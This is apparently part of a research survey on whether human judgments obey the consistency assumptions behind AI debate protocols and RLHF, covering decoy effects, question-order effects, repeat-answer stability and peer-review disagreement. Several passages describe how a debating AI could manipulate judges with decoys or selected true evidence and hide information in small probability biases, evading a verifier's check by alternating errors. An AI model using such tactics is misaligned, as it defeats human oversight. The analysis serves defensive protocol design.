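Suppose a shop sells one beer that costs $1.80 and scores 50 out of 100 in a blind taste test, and another that costs $2.60 and scores 70. The shop then adds a third beer that costs $3.00 and also scores 70. Nobody has a reason to buy the new beer, because the $2.60 one is as good and costs less. But adding it can make people more likely to choose the $2.60 beer. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*. The new beer is a *decoy*, an option that is clearly worse than one of the original options, the *target*, but not clearly worse than the other.

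In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) tested the effect on 153 business students with six kinds of product, including beers, cars and restaurants. Adding a decoy raised one car's share of choices from 44% to 66%. Across all products, decoys raised their targets' share by an average of 9.2 points, although students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time.

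These increases violate *regularity*, the condition that adding an option never makes people more likely to choose an existing one. Luce's choice axiom implies regularity. So does the mixture model, in which each answer comes from a randomly drawn ranking, because a report that ranks first among three still ranks first when one of the other two is removed. The attraction effect therefore means that the rankings, or their probabilities, change with the options on offer.

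The effect was weaker when the same people made both choices. Two weeks after the first session, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The targets' share was 53% without a decoy and 56% with one. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier choices.

### Numbers, pictures and tastes

In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin argue that the effect mostly depends on describing options with numbers. They asked people to choose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Adding a decoy, a 23% chance of $507, raised the share who chose the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When the chances appeared as shaded parts of a wheel instead of percentages, the share rose only from 24% to 26%.

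Over 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five that used only numbers and in two of the five that added pictures or descriptions. They found none in the 27 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise directly experience at least one attribute. A decoy sometimes seemed to hurt its target. When people tasted the options, adding a diluted grape drink lowered the share who chose the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, although this difference was not quite significant.

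*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reports similar results. Yang and Lynn tried 91 times to produce the effect and succeeded reliably only 11 times. With pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions, the effect appeared no more often than expected by chance.

The three researchers who first reported the effect replied in 2014 that it occurs only when people easily notice that the decoy is worse than the target, do not already have a firm preference between the original options, and do not find the decoy so unpleasant that it puts them off the target too. They argued that many of the failed attempts did not meet these conditions.

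Later experiments suggest that decoys can work without numbers, as long as people can see the attributes as amounts. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) showed people photographs of a big and a small bottle of olive oil, both full, and said that bigger bottles cost more. Without a decoy, 42.5% chose the big bottle. Adding a big bottle with less oil raised this to 69.9%, and adding a small bottle with less oil lowered it to 19.9%. When the options differed in qualities that are not amounts, such as colour, adding a decoy made people less likely to choose the option it was meant to promote.

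A judge who reads research reports mostly sees text, so decoys may have little influence. But a protocol that turns reports into numerical ratings could restore the effect. In one of the studies by Frederick and colleagues, people chose between televisions after looking at pictures of their image quality. A decoy raised its target's share from 34% to 41% among people who rated the image quality before choosing, but had no significant effect among those who rated it afterwards. A similar study with gambles found no such difference, so the evidence is mixed.

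A decoy can change the balance between the original options without making the target more popular overall. Suppose A and B each get 50 votes, and a decoy then takes ten from B. A now leads 50 to 40 but has gained no votes. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers on the attraction effect and two related effects, found robust changes in this balance but only weak increases in an option's share of all choices. A verifier who relies on the Bradley–Terry model needs the balance to stay the same. Asking about two reports at a time removes decoys, but not other kinds of context.

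### Choosing and pricing

People can prefer one of two options when they choose between them and the other when they set a price on each. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied pairs of bets with similar average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People often choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

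The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that these *preference reversals* came from flaws in the experiments, such as the lack of real money. In 1979 they reported experiments designed to rule out such explanations. Students who played for real money and chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for students with no money at stake. Students playing for real money who chose the riskier bet priced the safer one higher only 13% of the time.

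Few preference reversals involve intransitive choices. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman had people choose between bets, price them, and compare each one with a sum of money. Only about 10% of the reversals involved intransitive choices. In about two thirds, people had priced the riskier bet higher than their own choices implied. One explanation is that people focus more on the prize when they have to name an amount of money.

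A judge of research reports might similarly prefer report A in a direct comparison but give report B a higher score. The protocols based on transitivity use comparisons, while those based on additivity use scores. A judge could pass the tests for both properties and still rank the same reports differently in the two formats. A verifier therefore can't assume that scores predict comparisons and shouldn't let Alice choose the format for a disputed question.

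### One at a time or side by side

In 1996, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Some people saw one of two dictionaries, and others saw both. The average prices were:

| Entries | Condition | Price when seen alone | Price when seen with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 | Torn cover, otherwise like new | $20 | $27 |

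Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Hsee concluded that attributes that are hard to assess on their own, like the number of entries, have much more influence when people can compare options. This helps explain why people who saw only one set of dinnerware paid less for a larger set with some broken pieces than for a smaller, intact set.

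Debate tends to remove the comparison, because it narrows the dispute to one small question. Suppose the final question is whether a study with 400 participants provides strong evidence. A judge who does not know what sample size is normal in the field may rely on something easier to assess, such as the quality of the writing. Showing a second study would help the judge interpret the number. But a debater who picks the second study could make 400 look large by choosing one with 50 participants, or small by choosing one with 5,000.

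### The order of questions

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes a December 2008 poll in which people said whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the United States. Among people who had just said whether they approved of President George W. Bush's performance, 88% were dissatisfied, compared with 78% among people who had not.

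Expertise does not necessarily prevent such effects. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published a study in which more than 300 professional philosophers, and larger groups of other academics and non-academics, judged pairs of moral dilemmas. In one well-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. Someone can save them by diverting the trolley toward one person in the first dilemma, or by pushing one person into its path in the second. People who consider pushing first tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly.

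All three groups showed order effects of similar size. The order of the dilemmas also affected whether philosophers later endorsed general moral principles, such as the principle that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The choice of the first example in a debate could therefore affect the standard a judge applies to everything that follows.

### An equality between the two orders

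Although order changes the answers, one feature of them stays almost constant. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, illustrates this with a Gallup poll from September 1997 that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents answered about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. Clinton's rating was 50% in first place and 57% in second, and Gore's was 68% in first place and 60% in second. Leaving out people who did not answer yes or no to both questions, the results were:

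| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Only Clinton is honest | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| Only Gore is honest | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| Neither is honest | 28.87% | 21.30% |
| Total with different answers for the two men | 22.14% | 22.46% |

The total in the last row is nearly the same in both orders, although the share of people who called both men honest differs by seven points. Write *p*_AB(*i*, *j*) for the probability that people answer *i* to question A and *j* to question B when A comes first, and *p*_BA(*i*, *j*) for the probability of the same two answers when B comes first. The *QQ equality*, short for "quantum question", states that

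*p*_AB(yes, no) + *p*_AB(no, yes) = *p*_BA(yes, no) + *p*_BA(no, yes).

Probability theory does not require this equality, because the two orders are different situations and different people answer in each. In 2014, Zheng Wang, Tyler Solloway, Richard Shiffrin and Jerome Busemeyer tested the equality on 72 data sets and found that it held closely. According to *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016), 70 of these came from national surveys with 651 to 3,006 respondents each.

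A single survey of this size is a weak test of the equality. If 1,000 people split evenly between the two orders and 22% give different answers to the two questions, the difference between the two totals has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance could easily hide a departure of three or four points. The evidence for the equality is that it held across so many surveys with no parameters to adjust.

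### Where does the equality come from?

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory but does not require any quantum process in the brain. In its simplest version, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length 1 in a plane. Each question has a "yes" axis and a "no" axis at right angles, and B's axes are A's rotated by an angle θ. The probability of an answer is the square of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis, and giving the answer turns the arrow onto that axis.

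After either answer to A, the arrow lies on one of A's axes, so the answer to B differs from the answer to A with probability sin²θ. This probability is the same if B comes first. The order still affects how many people say "yes" to each question, because the first answer replaces the person's original state.

Versions with more dimensions also imply the equality. It is equivalent to an equal chance of matching answers in both orders, as *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) notes. Let *P* and *Q* be the projections onto "yes" for A and B. When A comes first, the chance of matching answers is the expected value of

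*PQP* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *Q*)(1 − *P*) = 1 − *P* − *Q* + *PQ* + *QP*.

Swapping *P* and *Q* leaves the right side unchanged, so the chance is the same when B comes first.

*Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) points out that the simplest quantum model implies the equality and also requires the second answer to differ from the first equally often after a "yes" and after a "no". In the Clinton-first half of the Gallup poll, 8% of those who called Clinton honest gave a different answer about Gore, compared with 38% of those who called Clinton dishonest. The poll therefore contradicts the simplest quantum model, even though it satisfies the equality.

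An ordinary habit of repeating answers can also produce the equality. Kang considers people who repeat their first answer with probability *r* and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If *a* and *b* are the chances of a "yes" to A and B in first place, the chance of different answers is

(1 − *r*)[*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*],

which is the same in both orders. For example, with *a* = 50%, *b* = 70% and *r* = 20%, 40% of people give different answers in either order. But moving B from first to second place lowers its share of "yes" answers from 70% to 66%.

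This model predicts larger order effects when the two questions' answer rates differ more. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship, with a correlation of 0.04, so simple repetition does not explain the survey results. The model also violates the equality if people repeat some answers more readily than others. If people in the example repeated a "yes" 30% of the time and a "no" 10% of the time, 42% would give different answers to the two questions when A came first and 38% when B came first.

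Another dispute concerns people who answer question A, then question B, then A again. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, argue that people usually repeat their first answer to A, and that standard quantum models can't account for both this and order effects. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested 325 people on 12 sets of issues and report that the answers supported the quantum prediction that answering B makes the second answer to A less certain. Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, use a more general model to account for both repeated answers and order effects.

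### How useful is the equality to a verifier?

A verifier could use the equality without knowing what causes it, but doing so would save little work. Two yes-or-no questions have three independent answer probabilities in each order, or six in total, and the equality reduces these to five. A verifier that knew all the probabilities for one order would still have to measure two for the other.

The equality can also hold when order matters, as it does in the Gallup poll. The surveys test it only for pools of people who each answer in one order, and a pool can satisfy it even if its members do not, because their deviations from it may cancel out.

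The equality may not hold in a debate, where new information often arrives between questions. In a poll about whether the disgraced baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, 34% of people gave different answers for the two players when asked about Rose first, and 19% did when asked about Jackson first. The usual explanation is that interviewers gave background information about each player just before asking about him. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that this information could count as part of the question, in which case the equality should have held.

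A developer who trains a model to stand in for human judges might want to test the equality on the model too. Kang tried this on a small language model, but its answers to 17 of 18 pairs of questions were almost completely predictable, and several results depended on which labels stood for "yes" and "no". The model's probabilities therefore could not substitute for the varied answers in a survey.

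### Making the context part of the question

Proofs about debate can accommodate all these effects if a question includes its context. "Is A better than B?" asked first and "Is A better than B?" asked after a question about C then count as different questions, each with its own answer probability, so the human oracle is well defined again. Black-box proofs still work because they don't require answers to different questions to be related.

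However, the verifier loses those relations. Ten reports form 45 pairs, which become 90 questions if the answer may depend on which report comes first. If it may also depend on the previous pair and its order, there are 90 × 88 = 7,920 questions. Transitivity would let the verifier infer some of these answers from others, but only if it holds across contexts or the verifier keeps the context the same.

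The verifier must also reproduce the context when checking an answer. In doubly-efficient debate, raters who test one of Alice's probabilities would have to read everything that could have influenced the original answer. If that includes the whole transcript, the amount they must read for each answer grows with the length of the debate, and the protocol loses much of its efficiency.

An answer can be correct for its context and still mislead. In the olive oil experiment, most people chose the small bottle when there was no decoy and the big bottle when there was a big decoy. Both answers are accurate, but they answer slightly different questions. If Alice can choose the decoy, she can get most honest judges to vote for whichever bottle she wants.

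A protocol can take some of these choices away from the debaters by showing two reports at a time, always asking for the same kind of answer, and tossing a coin to decide the order. Averaged over both orders, about 71% of the people in the Gallup table called Gore honest, and neither side could change that figure by choosing the order. But a protocol can't standardise the arguments, because the debaters supply them.

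### What accurate statements can still convey

A debater who has to be accurate can still choose which accurate statements to make. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is unsafe by selecting evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict on safety but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, which nobody has checked. That opinion becomes part of the context for any later question about the maintenance company.

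Where an error is found can also be evidence about the rest of a report. To adapt another of their examples, suppose a report has 40 errors, with 30 in one half and 10 in the other. If an AI system picks an error at random, it will come from the worse half 75% of the time, so its location is evidence of which half is worse. If the system instead chooses where to look first, it can influence the judge's impression of each half while reporting only real errors.

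Alice can also pass on information through the small biases that doubly-efficient debate tolerates in her stated probabilities. Holland and colleagues show that when *K* = 1, she can shift every probability by almost 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift. With a shift of 1/2400, that product reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so this channel is slow. The theorem does not measure how much she could convey by choosing among pieces of true evidence, as in the bridge example.

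The proposed remedy is to let Bob challenge the average error over many recent steps as well as a single error. With *K* = 1 and a window of 100 steps, the verifier would reject an average error of 1/6000 as well as a single error of 1/600. This requires human answers about all 100 steps and detects only errors that lean in one direction. Alice could avoid detection by alternating between probabilities that are slightly too high and slightly too low. The check also doesn't limit which true facts she mentions or in what order.

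## Do people give the same answer when asked again?

People nearly always repeat an answer when they clearly favour one option, but they often reverse themselves when the options are close. On contested moral choices, two answers from the same person differ about one time in five. A protocol that draws many answers to one question can still work if the probability of each answer stays fixed and the answers are independent, but neither can be assumed when all the answers come from one person.

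### Repeated choices between gambles

The economist Colin Camerer reported in 1989 that about 32% of people reversed their choice when they saw the same pair of gambles again. Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found a rate of about 27% that year, and John Hey and Chris Orme found about 25% in 1994. If the two answers are independent, someone who picks their favourite about 85% of the time would reverse their choice about 25% of the time.

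People reverse their answers most often when the options are close. In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people the same small bets, changing only the prize. As the prize rose, people accepted a bet gradually more often, rather than switching abruptly from refusing it to accepting it. Their answers varied most when the prize was in the middle of the range.

The same pattern would appear if a judge's comparison of two reports had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The judge would reverse 49% of repeated comparisons if the reports differed by 1 point, 27% if they differed by 5 points, and 4% if they differed by 10. An average reversal rate therefore depends on the questions as much as on the people. A debater who wants an unpredictable answer can steer the debate toward a close comparison.

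### How consistent are experts?

Professionals also contradict themselves when they judge the same case twice. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies of such repeated judgments, mostly in medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources and business. Average reliability differed widely between these fields, and also between repetitions close together and those separated in time. Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

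The psychologist James Shanteau collected correlations from separate studies of experts. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of judgments line up perfectly:

| Profession | Correlation with own earlier judgments | Correlation with colleagues' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Livestock judges | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Auditors | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Grain inspectors | 0.62 | 0.60 |
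| Pathologists | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Clinical psychologists | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The livestock judges each applied a stable standard, but it differed from judge to judge. The pathologists agreed with their own earlier answers no better than with each other's, so most of their disagreement looks like random error. The tasks differed between studies, so the table can't support a precise ranking of professions.

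People's answers can change even when their first and second answers are highly correlated. If a judge scores every report five points higher in the second month, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 1. In 2007, Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen reported that seven software professionals had estimated the work needed for the same tasks twice within three months. The first and second estimates had a correlation of 0.7, but they differed by an average of 71% per task.

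Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a related method, the *noise audit*, in their 2021 book *Noise*. An organisation gives the same cases to many of its professionals, who judge them separately. At one insurance company, the premiums that two underwriters set for the same customer typically differed by 55% of their average, while executives had expected about 10%. This audit measured differences between people. Kahneman and colleagues call the variation in one person's judgments of the same case *occasion noise*, and they think it is usually smaller than the variation between people.

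### Moral judgments over days and weeks

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. People rated each sacrifice from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), then rated it again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

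About 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it, or the reverse. The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. Ratings that crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, which is more than a small adjustment around the middle. Over the six dilemmas, 54% of people crossed the midpoint at least once. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66.

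In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated their questions many more times. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled.

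When almost everyone favoured the same patient, people picked their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three contested comparisons, they picked it 86% to 88% of the time. Given how much people varied, two answers from the same person to a contested question therefore differed about 20% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six comparisons.

The number of differences between the patients does not explain this, because one of the easy comparisons involved five differences, as did all three contested ones. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. On the contested comparisons, people were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, so haste is unlikely to explain those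 answers.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger group of 404 people who completed at least three sessions of a similar experiment. They departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

### Wavering or a change of mind?

A judge who gives a different answer when asked again may only be wavering, with the same probability of giving each answer as before, or may have changed their mind, which changes those probabilities. Doubly-efficient debate requires the probabilities to stay the same. A single reversal isn't enough to tell which has happened. Asking more times can help, because a real change should last, and people who keep changing their minds should contradict their earlier answers more often as time passes.

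Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third session. Those who had changed a judgment between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change it in the third, as one would expect if people waver on dilemmas they find difficult. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

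The ratings also became somewhat more stable. Between the second and third sessions, 12% crossed the midpoint, down from 14%, and the correlation was 0.74, up from 0.66. Part of this may be due to which participants returned, but if repetition itself makes people more consistent, their answer probabilities can change even when their opinions don't.

To look for changes in how people decide, Keswani and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's 60 answers in a session, then checked how often the formulas from two sessions made the same prediction. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). People whose answers were fairly stable tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues note that these people may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired.

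Others gave unstable answers, and the formulas fitted to their answers kept changing too. Some of this apparent change is probably estimation error. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated judges who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the formulas fitted to their answers in different sessions agreed on only 89% of comparisons. For real people, the figure was 80%, while formulas for two different people agreed on 73%.

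Interviews provide clearer examples of real change. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people, while explaining their reasons, changed their view of whether a feature was relevant. Two of them reconsidered whether it should matter that a patient has dependents. People also think about reasons in a debate, so debates may produce more changes of this kind than a survey that only repeats its questions.

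Over a week or two, most reversals look like wavering, and a few look like real changes of mind. These experiments can't rule out larger changes over months, which would make a model of the judge out of date. Keswani and colleagues found that even within two weeks, models trained on the least stable people's early answers usually became worse at predicting their later ones.

### Are repeated answers independent draws?

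A person's successive answers may depend on each other even if their overall answer rates stay the same. Psychologists have argued about this because Regenwetter and colleagues defended transitivity using tests that assume repeated answers are independent draws with fixed probabilities.

Suppose a judge answers the same two questions in each of 20 sessions. In the first ten, the judge prefers A to B and C to D. In the last ten, the judge prefers B to A and D to C. The judge picks each option half the time, as we would expect from coin tosses. But any two sessions differ on both questions or on neither, whereas with coin tosses about half of all pairs of sessions would differ on exactly one question.

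In *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, Birnbaum (2012) based a test on this difference. He counted the reversals between every pair of sessions and calculated the variance of these counts. He then shuffled the data many times and recalculated the variance to estimate what independent answers would produce. In the example, the variance is about 1.0, while independent answers would give about 0.5. His second test checks whether sessions that are further apart have more reversals. He applied both tests to the 18 students in Regenwetter's experiment on gambles, and eight students' answers failed at least one.

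In *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013), Regenwetter and four co-authors objected that Birnbaum's tests have unknown false-alarm rates. They also objected that the violations did not replicate within participants, since a student who failed with one set of gambles did not reliably fail with another. They argued that the original data easily passed an older test of independence whose statistical properties are known. In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (2013), Birnbaum rejected these objections and defended the shuffling method.

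Cha and colleagues argued that Birnbaum's true-and-error model, which lets true preferences change between blocks of questions, also implies independent answers. Birnbaum replied that it does not, because answers within a block come from the same true preferences even though the errors are independent.

Cha and colleagues conceded that methods based only on choice percentages give the wrong diagnosis in some of Birnbaum's hypothetical examples. It is also undisputed that the statistical test requires independence but the triangle inequality itself doesn't. If a person has a transitive ranking at every moment, their average choice probabilities satisfy the inequality even if the rankings drift.

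The dispute matters less to a verifier than the small amount of data behind it. Each student answered each question only 20 times, too few to detect slight dependence between answers. But slight dependence is enough to spoil the sampling step of doubly-efficient debate, which can require millions of answers.

### Asking many people instead of one

Nobody can answer a question hundreds of times without remembering it or losing interest, so a protocol that needs many answers to the same question must in practice ask different people once each. The probability of an answer then describes the pool of people, and it combines variation in each person's own answers with stable differences between people.

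In one of the contested kidney comparisons, 53% of all answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, mostly because people disagreed with each other rather than because individuals were undecided. Individuals picked their own usual choice 86% of the time. Two answers from the same person differed about 20% of the time, while answers from two randomly chosen people would differ about 50% of the time.

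The proof of doubly-efficient debate holds in both cases, as long as the verifier draws each rater at random from the same large pool. But repeated answers from one person give much less information about the pool than answers from different people. With the figures above, two answers from the same person have a correlation of about 0.6, so twenty answers from that person give only as much information about the pool's share as 1.6 answers from different people.

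Using a pool also changes what the protocol assumes, because the answer probability can shift as people join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. A protocol that recruits raters on weekdays for one session and at weekends for the next may be consulting two different oracles.

### Two committees for the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, have twice measured how much a verdict depends on who gives it. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They sent about 10% of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version from 2021, in which the reviewers did not know that anyone else was judging the same paper.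 The results were:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| One committee accepted and the other did not | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected if committees accepted papers at random, at the same rate | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |

A different committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. The committees agreed more often on which papers to reject, partly because they rejected most papers. Yearly submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become less consistent.

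They later showed the people in charge of the disputed reviews what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, they called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements were about the value of the work. In others, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite conclusions.

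Cortes and Lawrence also divided the variance in reviewers' scores into three parts. The paper's quality, as all its reviewers saw it, accounted for 1.28, and each reviewer's general leniency for 0.24. The reviewer's individual opinion of the paper accounted for 1.27. After correcting for leniency, two reviewers' scores for the same paper should have a correlation of

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) ≈ 0.50.

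Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 they measured between the committees' average scores. But averaging should cancel much of the individual opinion. With three independent reviewers per committee, the model predicts a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75, about three standard errors above the measured value. Committee members may therefore share some of their errors, perhaps because they discuss the paper. A verifier that treated them as independent would overestimate the precision of their average.

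According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), no other experiment has directly measured disagreement between whole committees. Huang used the spread of reviewers' scores to estimate this disagreement at 20% to 25% for ICLR, another machine learning conference, for the years 2017 to 2025. These estimates may be too low, because the same method predicts 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021 with four reviewers per paper, while the actual figure was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers.

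Reviewer disagreement at ICLR seemed to grow by 0.62 percentage points a year when Huang held the number of reviewers at two. Including withdrawn papers reduced this to 0.21 points, which was not statistically significant. A change in which items the data include can therefore look like a drift in judgment.

### How many raters, and what if their views drift?

Suppose that 70% of a large pool would say a study has a clear flaw. If the verifier picks *n* raters at random and each answers once, the standard error of their share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*). To get within five percentage points of the true share 95% of the time, the verifier needs

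*n* = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323 raters.

The earlier figure of 920 for the same precision is higher because it was calculated for 98% reliability using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every possible share. If the verifier instead asked 16 people 20 times each, and each person's answers had a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the 320 answers would give about as much precision as 26 independent ones. The margin of error would grow from 5 points to about 18.

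Suppose the pool's views drift between sessions, so that the share is 70% when Alice states it and 75% when the verifier samples it. With 323 raters, the verifier's estimate will be within five points of Alice's number only about half the time. Asking 10,000 raters would not help, because the estimate would settle near 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drift at the usual 5% significance level, the verifier would need about 1,250 raters in each session.

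Spreading the raters over several sessions helps if the share moves randomly around a fixed average. If the share varies between sessions with a standard deviation of five points, no number of raters in a single session can estimate the average to within five points 95% of the time. Five sessions with about 280 raters each would achieve that accuracy, provided the movements are independent. If the share is moving steadily in one direction, extra sessions only mix old views with new ones. A drift of five points is 30 times the tolerance of doubly-efficient debate with *K* = 1.

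## Do people who judge AI output show these regularities?

People who compare AI answers usually repeat a strong preference when asked again but often change a weak one. Their votes rank AI systems fairly consistently, although a single score for each system predicts some head-to-head win rates incorrectly. Nobody has shown that individual raters have circular preferences about AI output, but few datasets could show this because they rarely include repeated answers from the same person.

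### One score per answer

The usual form of preference training, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), turns people's choices between pairs of answers into scores. Developers build a *reward model*, which gives answer *y* to prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). They choose the scores so that the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices:

Pr[*y*₁ beats *y*₂] = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *r*(*x*, *y*₁))).

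Further training pushes the AI system toward high-scoring answers. An answer's score is the same whichever answer it is compared with, so the method assumes context independence as well as strong stochastic transitivity.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that scores fitted to raters' choices can rank outputs wrongly when raters notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose output A is better than B, and B is better than C. B and C are written alike, so the flaw in C is easy to spot next to B but hard to spot next to A. Raters pick A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. The majority is right on every pair, and the choices satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. But with equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores put B above A and predict that B beats A 53% of the time, because B beats C by a wider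 margin than A does.

When raters split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that few raters notice. Xing proves that the raters' choices alone can't distinguish these cases, however many votes there are.

### The same rater, asked again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small direct test in which ten people compared pairs of AI answers, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), compared with 34 of the other 46 (74%). In some of the mismatches, people may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. These rates are rough, but they fit the pattern found with gambles and kidney patients, where close choices are the least stable.

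Larger datasets contain some repetition by accident. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a collection of human ratings of AI answers, for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

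Ghafouri and colleagues call many such ratings *non-attitudes*, meaning answers people give only because the task requires one. They put 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in this category. But they selected these 44 for their inconsistency, so the proportion does not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

Wording also affects people's judgments. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of 281 cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

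These inconsistencies may not average out. The less consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point difference could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Raters can also be stable and still disagree. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two AI answers were. Their ratings changed little when a pair came back later in reverse order. But agreement between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

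Agreement depends heavily on the task. When people compared AI-generated research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time but directly contradicted each other only 10% of the time. Most other disagreements involved a tie. By contrast, in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of 300 AI answers had an average correlation of 0.97.

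### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Its leaderboard gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested these scores on 1.8 million votes about 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024.

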